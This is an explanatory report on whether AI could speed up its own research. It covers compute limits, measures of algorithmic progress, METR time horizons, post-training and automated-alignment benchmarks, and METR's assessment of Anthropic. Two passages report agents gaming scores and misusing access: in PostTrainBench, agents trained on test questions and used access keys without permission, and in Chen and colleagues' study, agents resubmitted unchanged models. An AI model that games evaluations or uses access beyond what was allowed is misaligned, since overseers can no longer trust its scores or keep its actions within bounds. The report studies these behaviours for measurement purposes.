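A fixed stock of compute limits how many experiments a company can run. Whether millions of AI researchers could overcome this limit depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), between labour and compute. This elasticity is the percentage by which companies raise their ratio of compute to labour when labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute. If σ is above 1, additional researchers can make up for fixed compute, for example by designing experiments more carefully, and acceleration again depends on whether λ exceeds β. If σ is below 1, fixed compute eventually limits total research effort, however many researchers there are.

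In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated σ from the choices that OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used much more of it per employee. This gave an estimate of 2.58, which means that labour and compute can easily replace each other.

But the models also grew, and experiments may have to grow with them to stay informative. Whitfill and Wu's other version therefore counts experiments near the scale of a company's largest models instead of raw compute. It gave a σ of −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers doesn't help without more experiments. Full automation could then cause an explosion only if ideas became easier to find as software improved, and in that case human researchers could have caused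 one without automation.

The same 27 company-years thus lead to opposite forecasts, and neither estimate is firm. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, the ratio that The Information reported for OpenAI in 2024. This implies that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, so they warn that the estimate near zero could be badly wrong. A later estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues implies that OpenAI used nine times as much compute for experiments as for final training runs that year. An error in the ratio doesn't matter if the true ratio was constant, but a gap this large shows how little outsiders know. The estimate of 2.58 fell below 1, to 0.89, when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute differently.

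A σ below 1 would still allow a large temporary speed-up. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson considers a value equivalent to about 0.83 and finds that an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would speed up software progress about 30-fold. The maximum speed-up falls quickly as σ falls. If labour and compute start with equal weight, the same formula allows only a doubling at a σ of 0.5, and no gain at zero. Davidson thinks very low values are implausible for raw compute, because the ratio of compute to labour has changed enormously without either becoming a hard bottleneck, but concedes that this argument is weaker if the relevant input is near-frontier experiments.

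Ho and Whitfill assume the case in between, where σ is exactly 1. More researchers then always help, but they help less if compute doesn't grow. They estimate that compute makes up about two-thirds of OpenAI's research spending, so they cut r to a third of its measured value. That lowers 1.2 to 0.4 and 1.9 to 0.6, so progress would slow after automation. Davidson and Houlden's simulation gives compute a weight of only one half in its middle case. A weight of two-thirds would reduce their middle value of r from 1.2 to 0.8.

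Much therefore depends on how much researchers can learn about large models from small experiments. Whitfill and Wu allow for extrapolation from small experiments but assume that researchers never get better at it, though AI researchers might. Chan and colleagues point out that people already extrapolate from very small training runs, and think that more research could plausibly improve the method.

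### Algorithms that needed scale

The history of language models gives some idea of how well small experiments predict large ones. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for an earlier estimate that better algorithms made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed innovations from a small model and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same performance. The innovations included the switch from LSTMs, an older type of neural network, to transformers, the type used in today's language models. Together, the changes they tested made training only 7.9 times as efficient. Adding published estimates for other changes raised the total to about 76 times, still nearly 300 times smaller than the earlier estimate.

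Gundlach and colleagues found much of the missing gain when they trained models of different sizes. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from about eightfold at an easy performance target to 29-fold at a harder one that took more compute. They estimated by extrapolation that it reached 352-fold at 2023 training budgets. A better balance between model size and training data, called Chinchilla scaling, contributed another 3.7-fold gain. On a logarithmic scale, the transformer and Chinchilla scaling account for 88% of the progress the team could reconstruct, which totaled 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year.

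If this is right, past estimates of r credit research with gains that companies could get only because they were also buying more compute. Chan and colleagues accept that r would be lower if compute grew slowly or not at all.

The measured rate of progress also depends on the point of comparison. Suppose a company trains larger and larger transformers with a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only part of the model for each word. Its algorithms improve by about 63% a year compared with LSTMs, but they show no improvement compared with ordinary transformers because they are always twice as efficient.

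Small experiments would have revealed only part of this. They would have shown that transformers beat LSTMs, but not by how much. They would have missed the benefit of Chinchilla scaling, because the earlier recipe worked about equally well at the sizes its inventors had tested. Gundlach and colleagues' conclusions also depend on a long extrapolation, since their largest models had only 29 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training). Their study did not cover progress since 2023, including most of the work on reasoning models, which generate long chains of reasoning before they answer.

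Cunningham and colleagues accept that progress has favoured large models, but suggest that researchers developed algorithms suited to those models because compute kept growing. If compute stopped growing, researchers would have a reason to look for algorithms that make better use of a fixed budget, as academic groups already do to some extent. Rapid self-improvement might then continue, although nobody knows how many such algorithms there are to find.

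### Data, stubborn tasks and long training runs

AI companies may also run short of data. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of internet data will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. In mathematics and coding, companies have partly made up for this by letting models attempt problems and learn from automatic checks of the results. This method also suits AI research, because an AI system can change a training program and quickly see whether the change helped. In biology, checking an answer may require slow and expensive experiments. A shortage of data might therefore hold back broad capabilities while AI research continued to speed up.

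Researchers disagree about how much past progress came from better data. Cunningham and colleagues cite the researcher Beren Millidge's argument that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. Gundlach and colleagues found a smaller potential role for data in the years up to 2023, since most older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another in efficiency. Better filtering of internet text seems to be a one-time gain. But AI systems could help produce new training problems and check the answers, so a large role for data wouldn't rule out a feedback loop.

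Tasks that resist automation could also limit progress. Suppose training has two necessary parts, each using half the compute, and AI can improve only one. Even if AI reduced that part's compute to zero, training would still need half as much compute as before, so efficiency would only double. Cunningham and colleagues expect this sort of progress to come in spurts that stall unless AI also learns to improve the other part. In Davidson and colleagues' model of the whole economy, fast enough automation overcomes such bottlenecks, but this result is theoretical. Chan and colleagues say there are no data on which tasks will be hardest to automate or how much they would slow the rest. Records from inside companies, such as those from METR's search for bottlenecks at Anthropic, may help fill this gap.

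Long training runs conflict with the fastest forecasts. By the ninth doubling in Chan and colleagues' calculation, software efficiency doubles about every two weeks, so about six doublings would have to fit into one three-month training run. Companies could keep up that pace only by training existing models further or by shortening their runs. Forethought suggests shorter runs, but a company that uses a doubling of efficiency to halve the training time gets the same model sooner, not a better one. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either approach can go.

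### The 15% threshold

Cunningham and colleagues calculated that AI progress will accelerate by itself only if each point gained on the Epoch Capabilities Index makes research about 15% more productive. One point is the gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8. Models gain about 6.5 points when training compute rises by a factor of e (about 2.7), and Cunningham and colleagues assume that an equal rise in algorithmic efficiency has the same effect. One more point therefore takes about 15% more algorithmic efficiency. If r is 1, that takes about 15% more research effort, which has to come from the productivity gained with the previous point.

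The estimate of the actual gain starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent, Claude Code. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more. When Anthropic surveyed its engineers, they reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. If the gain was zero at the start and then grew by the same percentage with each point, each point raised productivity by about 9%, because 1.09 multiplied by itself 16 times is about 4.

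Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a twofold gain would mean only about 4% a point. Speeding up people's work also raises research effort by a smaller percentage, because labour is only one of the inputs. However, an average over 16 points would not show a recent increase in the gain per point. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, each would have added 19%.

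The threshold is just as uncertain. It assumes that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple every year, and other estimates of algorithmic progress change it considerably:

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | What the estimate covers | r | Threshold per index point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1-fold | Pretraining (Gundlach and colleagues) | 0.7 | 23% |
| 3-fold | Pretraining (used by Cunningham and colleagues) | 1.0 | 15% |
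| 3.5-fold | All of model development | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10-fold | All of model development (Epoch AI) | 2.1 | 7% |

If algorithms improve tenfold a year, a gain of 9% a point is already enough to meet the threshold. But research effort may also be growing more than threefold a year, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

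Cunningham and colleagues describe another way to estimate the gain, based on what companies spend on running AI for research. According to older data on the trade-off between training and running models, one more index point has the same effect as running 15% to 30% more AI researchers. If companies divide their budgets sensibly, the gain in total research effort equals that percentage times the share of research spending that goes to running AI. The gain would reach 15% only if that share were at least half. No data on the actual share are available, so the existing evidence is compatible both with feedback far below the threshold and with feedback that has recently passed it.

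### Measurements that would narrow the range

AI companies have many of the missing figures. They could improve the estimates of both growth rates in r by publishing how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and running AI systems, and how much compute they use to train each model. Outsiders have had little reliable information on training compute since 2024.

We can't tell from past records what happens when research labour multiplies while compute stays fixed, because the two have grown together. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how much progress they make. Cunningham and colleagues suggest making such a trial cheaper by using AI agents in place of people. Asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both would be cheaper still. The most direct test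 of the 15% threshold would be a randomised trial in which research teams worked with AI models of different capability.

Ho and Whitfill also want experiments that separate the effects of better data from those of better algorithms, and that test whether algorithms discovered in small training runs still work in large ones. The large-scale tests would be the hardest to arrange, because they require training runs of frontier size, which very few organisations can afford.

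## Controlled tests of AI on research tasks

The growth models above start from the point when AI systems can do all of AI research. Controlled tests help show how close AI systems are to that point. In these tests, an AI system works on a defined task under fixed rules, and a grader scores the result, often against what skilled people achieved. Most of the tests measure how well AI systems carry out research once someone has set the goal and the scoring method. A smaller, newer group measures how well AI systems choose what to work on, and their results are much weaker on these tests.

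### Time horizons

A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that an AI system completes with a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

1. METR assembled over a hundred self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with results that a program can score.
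2. Professionals with about five years' relevant experience did most of the tasks as fast as they could. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, and uses estimates for some of the remaining tasks.
3. An AI agent, meaning a model with software tools that let it act on its own, attempts each task six times.
4. METR fits a curve that falls from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones, and finds the length at which it crosses 50%.

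With task length on a logarithmic scale, the curve is:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon, and b is how steeply the success rate falls as t increases. The 80% horizon is always shorter than h. It is a quarter of h if b is 1, and about a tenth of h if b is 0.6.

An agent's two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and the agent typically finishes several times faster. Its success rate on a particular two-hour task can also be far from 50%. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people who were new to the task, so METR compares a two-hour task with two hours of work by a new hire or a freelancer. Someone who already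 knew the project would need less time.

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that horizons had doubled about every seven months for six years, or slightly more than tripled each year. Growth has since looked faster, at roughly tenfold a year, or doubling in under four months. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which reproduces METR's figures as of October 2026, lists horizons of about 4.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which METR added in February 2026.

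The second figure is very uncertain. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, as the newsletter Understanding AI points out. At the original rate of progress, going from the bottom of that range to the top would take more than two years. The interval is wide because METR can estimate h precisely only if the agent fails at enough of the longer tasks, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones. Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report*. METR enlarged the set in January, but the new set still had relatively few tasks that the latest models could not do, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026).

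Because there are so few failures, the estimates depend more on how METR analyses the data. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one statistical mistake cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20% but changed those of older models less. In May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. By October it had added no newer model.

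Agents can do some much longer tasks. In April 2026, METR reported early results from the MirrorCode benchmark, in which agents completed coding tasks that would take people weeks, including rebuilding a 16,000-line program. These tasks are unusually well specified. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a METR researcher guessed that time horizons on METR's usual kind of task would pass 100 hours by the end of 2026. For that to happen, horizons would have to double about every three months from Claude Opus 4.6 onward. The researcher also doubted that METR could build tasks hard enough to check this.

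Longer tests cost more to build and to run with human participants, so the problem is likely to persist. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) argues that test designers now have to give up at least one of text-only tasks, short tasks, easy grading, and human experts who do better than the AI.

### Improving a model within fixed limits

RE-Bench was an early attempt to compare people and AI agents on AI research. METR released it in November 2024 with data from 71 attempts by human experts at research engineering tasks, and results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-preview. It is now mainly of historical interest because METR included its tasks in the time-horizon set, which the newest models have nearly exhausted.

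*PostTrainBench* (2026) tests AI agents on a larger task, post-training, which turns a base model that only continues text into a useful assistant. According to Epoch AI, the agent receives a small base model, one high-end graphics processor and ten hours. It chooses its own data and methods, without starter code or human help. The full benchmark combines four base models with seven tests.

The human comparison is indirect because it uses the official assistants that companies made from the same base models. The companies had far more resources, but they were building general assistants, whereas the agent only has to raise the score on one test at a time. In March 2026 the best agent averaged 23.2%, against 51.1% for the official assistants.

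*TrainExplorer* (2026) reported results for newer agents in November. With one of the base models, Qwen3-4B, the best general-purpose agent was OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Test | Base model | Agent | Official model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calling software functions (BFCL) | 0.0 | 93.5 | 84.0 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 21.1 | 75.0 | 82.2 |
| Short programs (HumanEval) | 6.1 | 56.1 | 70.1 |
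| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 4.9 | 30.5 | 33.3 |
| Health questions (HealthBench) | 0.0 | 27.5 | 29.6 |
| Open-ended requests (ArenaHard) | 0.4 | 13.6 | 49.2 |
| Weighted average of all seven tests | 4.5 | 36.5 | 44.8 |

On average, the agent closed about four-fifths of the performance gap between the base model and the official one. The March figures average over all four base models, so comparing the two sets of results doesn't give an exact rate of progress. The agent did best at calling software functions, where a program can easily check the answer, and worst at open-ended requests, where quality is largely a matter of judgement.

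Agents also cheated in ways that would have inflated their scores. *PostTrainBench* reports that some trained on the test questions, some downloaded a finished assistant instead of making one, and some used access keys they came across to generate training data without permission. A score is therefore weak evidence of an agent's ability until someone has checked how the agent got it.

### Running a whole study

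Chan and colleagues report that an automated system generated ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. Lu and colleagues described the system in *Nature* in March 2026. Workshops usually have lower standards for acceptance than the main conference, and a single acceptance doesn't show how often the system would succeed. The result is better evidence that AI can link the stages of research than that the research it produces is valuable.

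A stronger test came in August. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether AI agents could invent training methods that make models behave better. It covered ten failures that public benchmarks can measure, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a method, trained a small open model for about 30 minutes, saw its score and tried again. The agents shared their results and code with each other.

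The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model, and the evaluator rejected any method that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. The best methods reduced all ten failures. They also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety had up to eight hours each and submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. However, the researchers never saw how their ideas performed and could not revise them, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored attempts. Because the scores are noisy, picking the highest of so many overstates how good the method is. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct contest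 between people and AI. They note that an agent cost about $4 an hour, against $150 for a researcher, so companies could afford a lot of trial and error.

The agents didn't seem to need human direction either. Chen and colleagues compared 30 runs that started from the researchers' ideas with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, and performance was similar. But both groups had read the same literature and were aiming at the same human-made benchmarks. When agents optimised for only one benchmark, their improvements didn't carry over to other tests, so choosing the benchmarks was an important part of the research.

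Another experiment in the study came closer to recursive self-improvement. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8, using only about 2,400 examples. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the resulting model scored 65% on an automated audit of its behaviour, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The result shows that a weaker system can do useful work on a stronger successor, although the audit covered only the ten chosen failures and the work did not make the successor more capable.

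Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4%). Most cases were crude attempts to get a higher score by chance, in which the agent resubmitted an unchanged model. None of the 39 methods became the reported solution. The researchers warn that an agent trying harder to avoid detection might cheat more successfully. They also warn that some failures appear only after days of work, which would make it harder to test hundreds of fixes.

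Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that much of alignment research consists of tasks that people find hard to judge. Without a reliable benchmark, even honest automated researchers could produce convincing results with systematic errors that neither people nor other agents spot. The same problem would arise in any part of AI research where success is hard to measure.

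### Choosing what to study

Good research depends on choosing worthwhile questions as well as running experiments well. Researchers call the ability to choose such questions "taste". Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested this ability in AI models using 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. For each pair, the model had to pick the proposal that experienced researchers preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with them 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers.

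Random guessing on 92 pairs would score between about 40% and 60% 95% of the time, so even the best model's score was barely distinguishable from chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored close to chance, although they were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

The human figure depends on discussion and filtering. Researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time before discussing the proposals. Agreement rose to 68% after they had talked in pairs and Baig and colleagues had kept only the judgements made with strong confidence. It reached 77% once Baig and colleagues also dropped pairs of proposals with similar scores. The models did not discuss the proposals. When a reader of *TASTE* objected to this, a co-author accepted that it would be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have talked.

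A more basic limitation is that the benchmark rewards agreement with researchers, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which would have succeeded. An AI with better judgement than the researchers would lose points whenever it correctly disagreed with them. Chan and colleagues cite work in which AI systems were, in some situations, better than experts at predicting which research ideas would succeed.

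Two other recent tests nevertheless point to weak judgement. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared over 90,000 AI-generated proposals with papers that human researchers published in the same areas that year. The AI systems were fairly good at finding the broad directions that people were pursuing, but worse at turning them into concrete approaches. Experts also rated the proposals and papers without knowing which were which, to test whether the AI systems' unusual ideas were opportunities that researchers had missed. They gave the lowest ratings to proposals whose ideas appeared in none of the human papers.

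*rTaste* (2026) gave agents a recent paper with its code and asked them to propose five inexpensive follow-up experiments, forecast their results, and rank them. The agents' forecasts were better than a simple base rate. But the test did not show that the experiment they ranked first was any better than the one they wrote down first. Working in teams did not measurably improve the agents' proposals either.

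If good judgment about which experiments to run remains scarce, the people who choose them may limit the pace of research. Running many experiments can partly make up for poor choices, as the August study showed, because an agent that can test 150 ideas doesn't need to know in advance which is best. This works when a test takes half an hour on one processor, but it is much less useful when each test requires a large training run.

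### Developers with and without AI

The tests so far mostly involve AI systems working alone. In early 2025, METR tested whether AI makes people faster, using 16 experienced developers working on open-source projects they knew well. Each of the 246 tasks was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI tools. The developers took 19% longer on tasks that allowed AI, yet believed it had made them faster.

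That result comes from early-2025 tools and developers who knew their code unusually well, so it is weak evidence about today's agents. The gap between the developers' beliefs and the measured effect remains more relevant, because it shows that people can be wrong even about whether AI speeds up or slows down their own work. That is a reason to be cautious about the productivity estimates that AI companies collect from their staff.

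METR tried to repeat the measurement with newer tools, but reported in February 2026 that wider use of AI had created selection effects. A randomised trial requires developers to do some tasks without AI. Those who rely on it heavily may refuse to take part, or hold back the tasks where it helps most, which would make the trial underestimate the benefit. METR decided to redesign the experiment. The follow-up did not produce a reliable replacement for the old figure, and it showed that the original design becomes harder to use as the tools become more useful.

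METR has also looked for substitutes for controlled tests. In one analysis, it used 5,305 records of its technical staff working with Claude Code to estimate an upper limit on the time saved.

### From passing a test to speeding up a laboratory

AI could score well on tests and still slow developers down partly because automatic graders check only some of what makes work useful. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) examined this for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems in open-source software. An AI system passes if its code change satisfies the project's automated tests. METR asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, to review 296 AI-written changes. The changes covered 95 problems and came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI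 had written each change.

Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, so METR also had them review 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and they approved only 68%. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 68%, so that a rate of 34% counted as 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the automated tests. Some didn't fix the problem or broke other code, while others were badly written or ignored the project's conventions.

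The AI systems had only one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. So METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code, and newer models may do better. Automated tests can also be too strict. OpenAI notes that some were written to check one particular solution, so they reject others that work. But in METR's small check of failed changes, this happened for only one of 27 problems.

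Research probably involves more of these hidden requirements than fixing a small software bug does. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 still failed some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. Such failures matter even if they are rare, because somebody has to notice them and take over.

Even a perfect score on these tests would leave unknown how much AI would speed up a whole laboratory. Suppose that writing code and running experiments take up 60% of a team's time, and that AI makes this part ten times as fast. The remaining 40% takes as long as before, so the team becomes about 2.2 times as fast. If AI did its part instantly, the team would be only 2.5 times as fast. Progress could speed up by less than these figures if the team has to wait for compute, or by more if AI lets it try things that nobody had time for.

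METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) explains why gains are hard to measure when AI changes which tasks people do. When AI makes some tasks quicker, people do more of them, including many they would previously have skipped. AI might save ten hours on an analysis that was worth spending only one hour on. The time saved on new tasks, the time saved on old ones and the increase in the value of the work can therefore differ greatly. A test with a fixed list of tasks can't measure how researchers change what they work on.

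## Records from inside AI companies

A company's own records cover work that no test includes, such as failed training runs, meetings, time spent waiting for compute and analyses that nobody would have attempted without AI. Good enough records would show whether the whole company is improving its models faster than it used to. Outsiders rarely see these records. AI companies mostly publish counts of activity, such as how much code their engineers produce, and activity can grow much faster than progress. In 2026, however, Anthropic let METR examine its internal data for eleven weeks.

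### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, the staff saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal staff surveys, spending on AI agents, records of training compute and headcount, and estimates of past algorithmic progress. They also held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

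The main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared the trend in scores before and after October 2025 and found that the index had since risen 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), or about two years of earlier progress in one year. Anthropic's report on its Haiku 5.5 model had put the speed-up at 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes new models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them, which finished training between July and October.

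METR also gave a broader judgement based on all the evidence its staff saw. Most of those who worked on the project think Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace.

METR had Anthropic's figures for training compute and is confident that faster growth in it did not cause the acceleration in Anthropic's index. Faster growth was an obvious possible cause, because Anthropic's Mythos models seemed to belong to a new, larger class. But Anthropic had been increasing its training compute all along, and steady growth in compute produces a steady rise in the index. To double the slope, compute would have to grow much faster than before. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) puts the recent trend on METR's graph at 29 points a year, which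 implies about 15 points a year before the slope doubled. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that models gain about 6.5 points when training compute rises 2.7-fold. If Anthropic's index has the same scale, the extra 14 points a year would require roughly an additional eightfold rise in compute every year. A company that used to quadruple its training compute each year would now have to multiply it by more than 30.

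If compute contributed no more than before, better software must account for the extra progress. Davidson and Houlden attribute about half of AI's earlier progress to software. If they are right, software progress would have to triple for the overall pace to double.

METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. If Anthropic is moving at twice its old pace, this means it would move at about 1.2 times that pace without AI's help. The 80% is a judgement, because no one can observe how fast the same research would have gone without AI. Other causes probably played a large role in late 2025, when the acceleration began. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people. It can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers described "signs of life".

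### What could make the estimate wrong

Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted this criticism in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), but argued that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would help other companies go faster. McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research but said it was hard to tell by how much.

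METR, an outside reviewer, concluded that Anthropic's public risk report in August understated how much AI was accelerating the company's research, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at the time, so it might have had a reason to exaggerate its progress. The public report said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models it had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe,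 but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The 1.9 figure also depends on how the scores are analysed. Other reasonable methods gave METR anything from 1.1 to 2.9. When it included models from all developers, the speed-up was 1.4. To explain the gap, METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, or that the company may tune its models to benchmarks less than others do.

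dprkay found that another pattern fits METR's graph quite well, with a jump in capability when the Mythos models arrived and a trend 1.63 times as steep afterwards. The difference matters for any forecast. A jump brings later milestones forward by a fixed amount, while a steeper trend saves more time the further away the milestone is.

The index mostly covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, and some of its benchmarks are close to their maximum scores. Progress on less clearly specified work may have been slower, so the doubling doesn't translate directly into faster progress towards machines that can do most cognitive work. However, METR also saw signs that the index has at times understated how quickly AI's real-world effects were growing.

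The period before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow for Anthropic. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts begun in 2024, offers a rival explanation based on this possibility. OpenAI's scores on the ordinary Epoch index began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Coding agents were still too weak to explain that change. Anthropic's scores also began to rise about twice as fast, but not until late 2025. Both companies may therefore have got the same boost from large-scale reinforcement learning, with Anthropic getting it later.

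An analysis by Epoch AI makes this more plausible. On three measures of capability, reasoning models brought a one-time jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. A fourth measure showed no acceleration. METR accepts that such causes may have played a part in late 2025 but thinks AI's own contribution has since become larger. Anthropic probably redacted the evidence that could settle the disagreement.

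### Evidence from OpenAI and Google

OpenAI has published different data, which come from pretraining, where a model learns to predict text. The data give the log-perplexity of 13 models on the same set of OpenAI's internal code. Log-perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, and it is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the words that actually come next. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast.

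This doesn't mean that OpenAI as a whole is progressing seven times as fast, because the earlier figure is very low. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4, which was almost three years older. OpenAI made nearly all its progress in those years through later stages of training. The sudden change might also come partly from the measurement, a concern Toby Ord has raised. OpenAI says its test set is small. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, the company also changed how its models split text into units, which makes the older scores harder to compare with newer ones.

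A larger model trained on more compute would also have a lower log-perplexity, even if methods hadn't improved. GPT-4.5, which was unusually large, scored about as well as the much later GPT-5.5. Without figures for the compute behind each model, outsiders can't tell how much of the recent fall in log-perplexity comes from better methods and how much from more compute.

The OpenAI data weaken the idea that each company got a single boost from reasoning models. Companies teach models to reason mainly after pretraining, so this training can't directly explain a faster fall in pretraining loss. OpenAI's progress sped up in 2024, and its pretraining now seems to have sped up too. AI assistance could be the cause, but so could larger models or a renewed effort on pretraining.

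Other internal data show less dramatic progress. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam looked at figures from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs in their own research. This work is messier than benchmark tasks, and the pieces of it that AI can complete are much shorter. Between June and October 2026, the length of internal OpenAI tasks that AI completed 80% of the time also grew far more slowly than extrapolating METR's time horizons would suggest. Naam attributes the difference to benchmarks favouring tasks that a computer can mark.

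Four months is a short period, and the mix of tasks staff give to AI may have changed as they learned to trust it with harder ones. But if the slower growth continues, AI will become able to do research unaided later than its benchmark scores suggest. It could still double the pace of research before then, because people can divide a long project into pieces AI can handle.

### Code, research share and staff polls

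Anthropic has published more figures about its internal use of AI than most companies. They measure different things:

| Measure at Anthropic | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Code written by Claude | Over 90% in September 2026 | Share of code contributions, whatever their value |
| Code per engineer | Over 45 times the 2024 level in the third quarter of 2026 | Daily quantity of code |
| Research led by Claude | 26% in August 2026, under 1% in February | Share of research and development, as rated by Anthropic's models |
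| Productivity with the latest internal model | About 12-fold in October 2026 | Employees' own estimates |
| Progress on the capability index | About 1.9-fold since October 2025 | Improvement in the models themselves |

Tom's Hardware reported in June that Claude was already writing more than 80% of Anthropic's code, and that share rose only a little over the summer. The quantity of code grew much faster. In the second quarter, Anthropic's engineers contributed eight times as much code per day as in earlier years, which the company called "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. A quarter later, it reported a 45-fold increase over 2024. The two comparisons use slightly different baselines, but the amount of code clearly multiplied within months. The capability index shows no sign that research sped up nearly as much in that time.

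Some of Anthropic's internal tests, which measure quality as well as quantity, show large gains in skills that matter for AI research. On the company's hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks, Claude succeeded 76% of the time in May 2026, up 50 percentage points from six months before, Tom's Hardware reports. In another test, each new model tries to make the same training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. But the training code is a fixed exercise, so a 52-fold gain there doesn't mean that Anthropic can now train its real models 52 times as fast.

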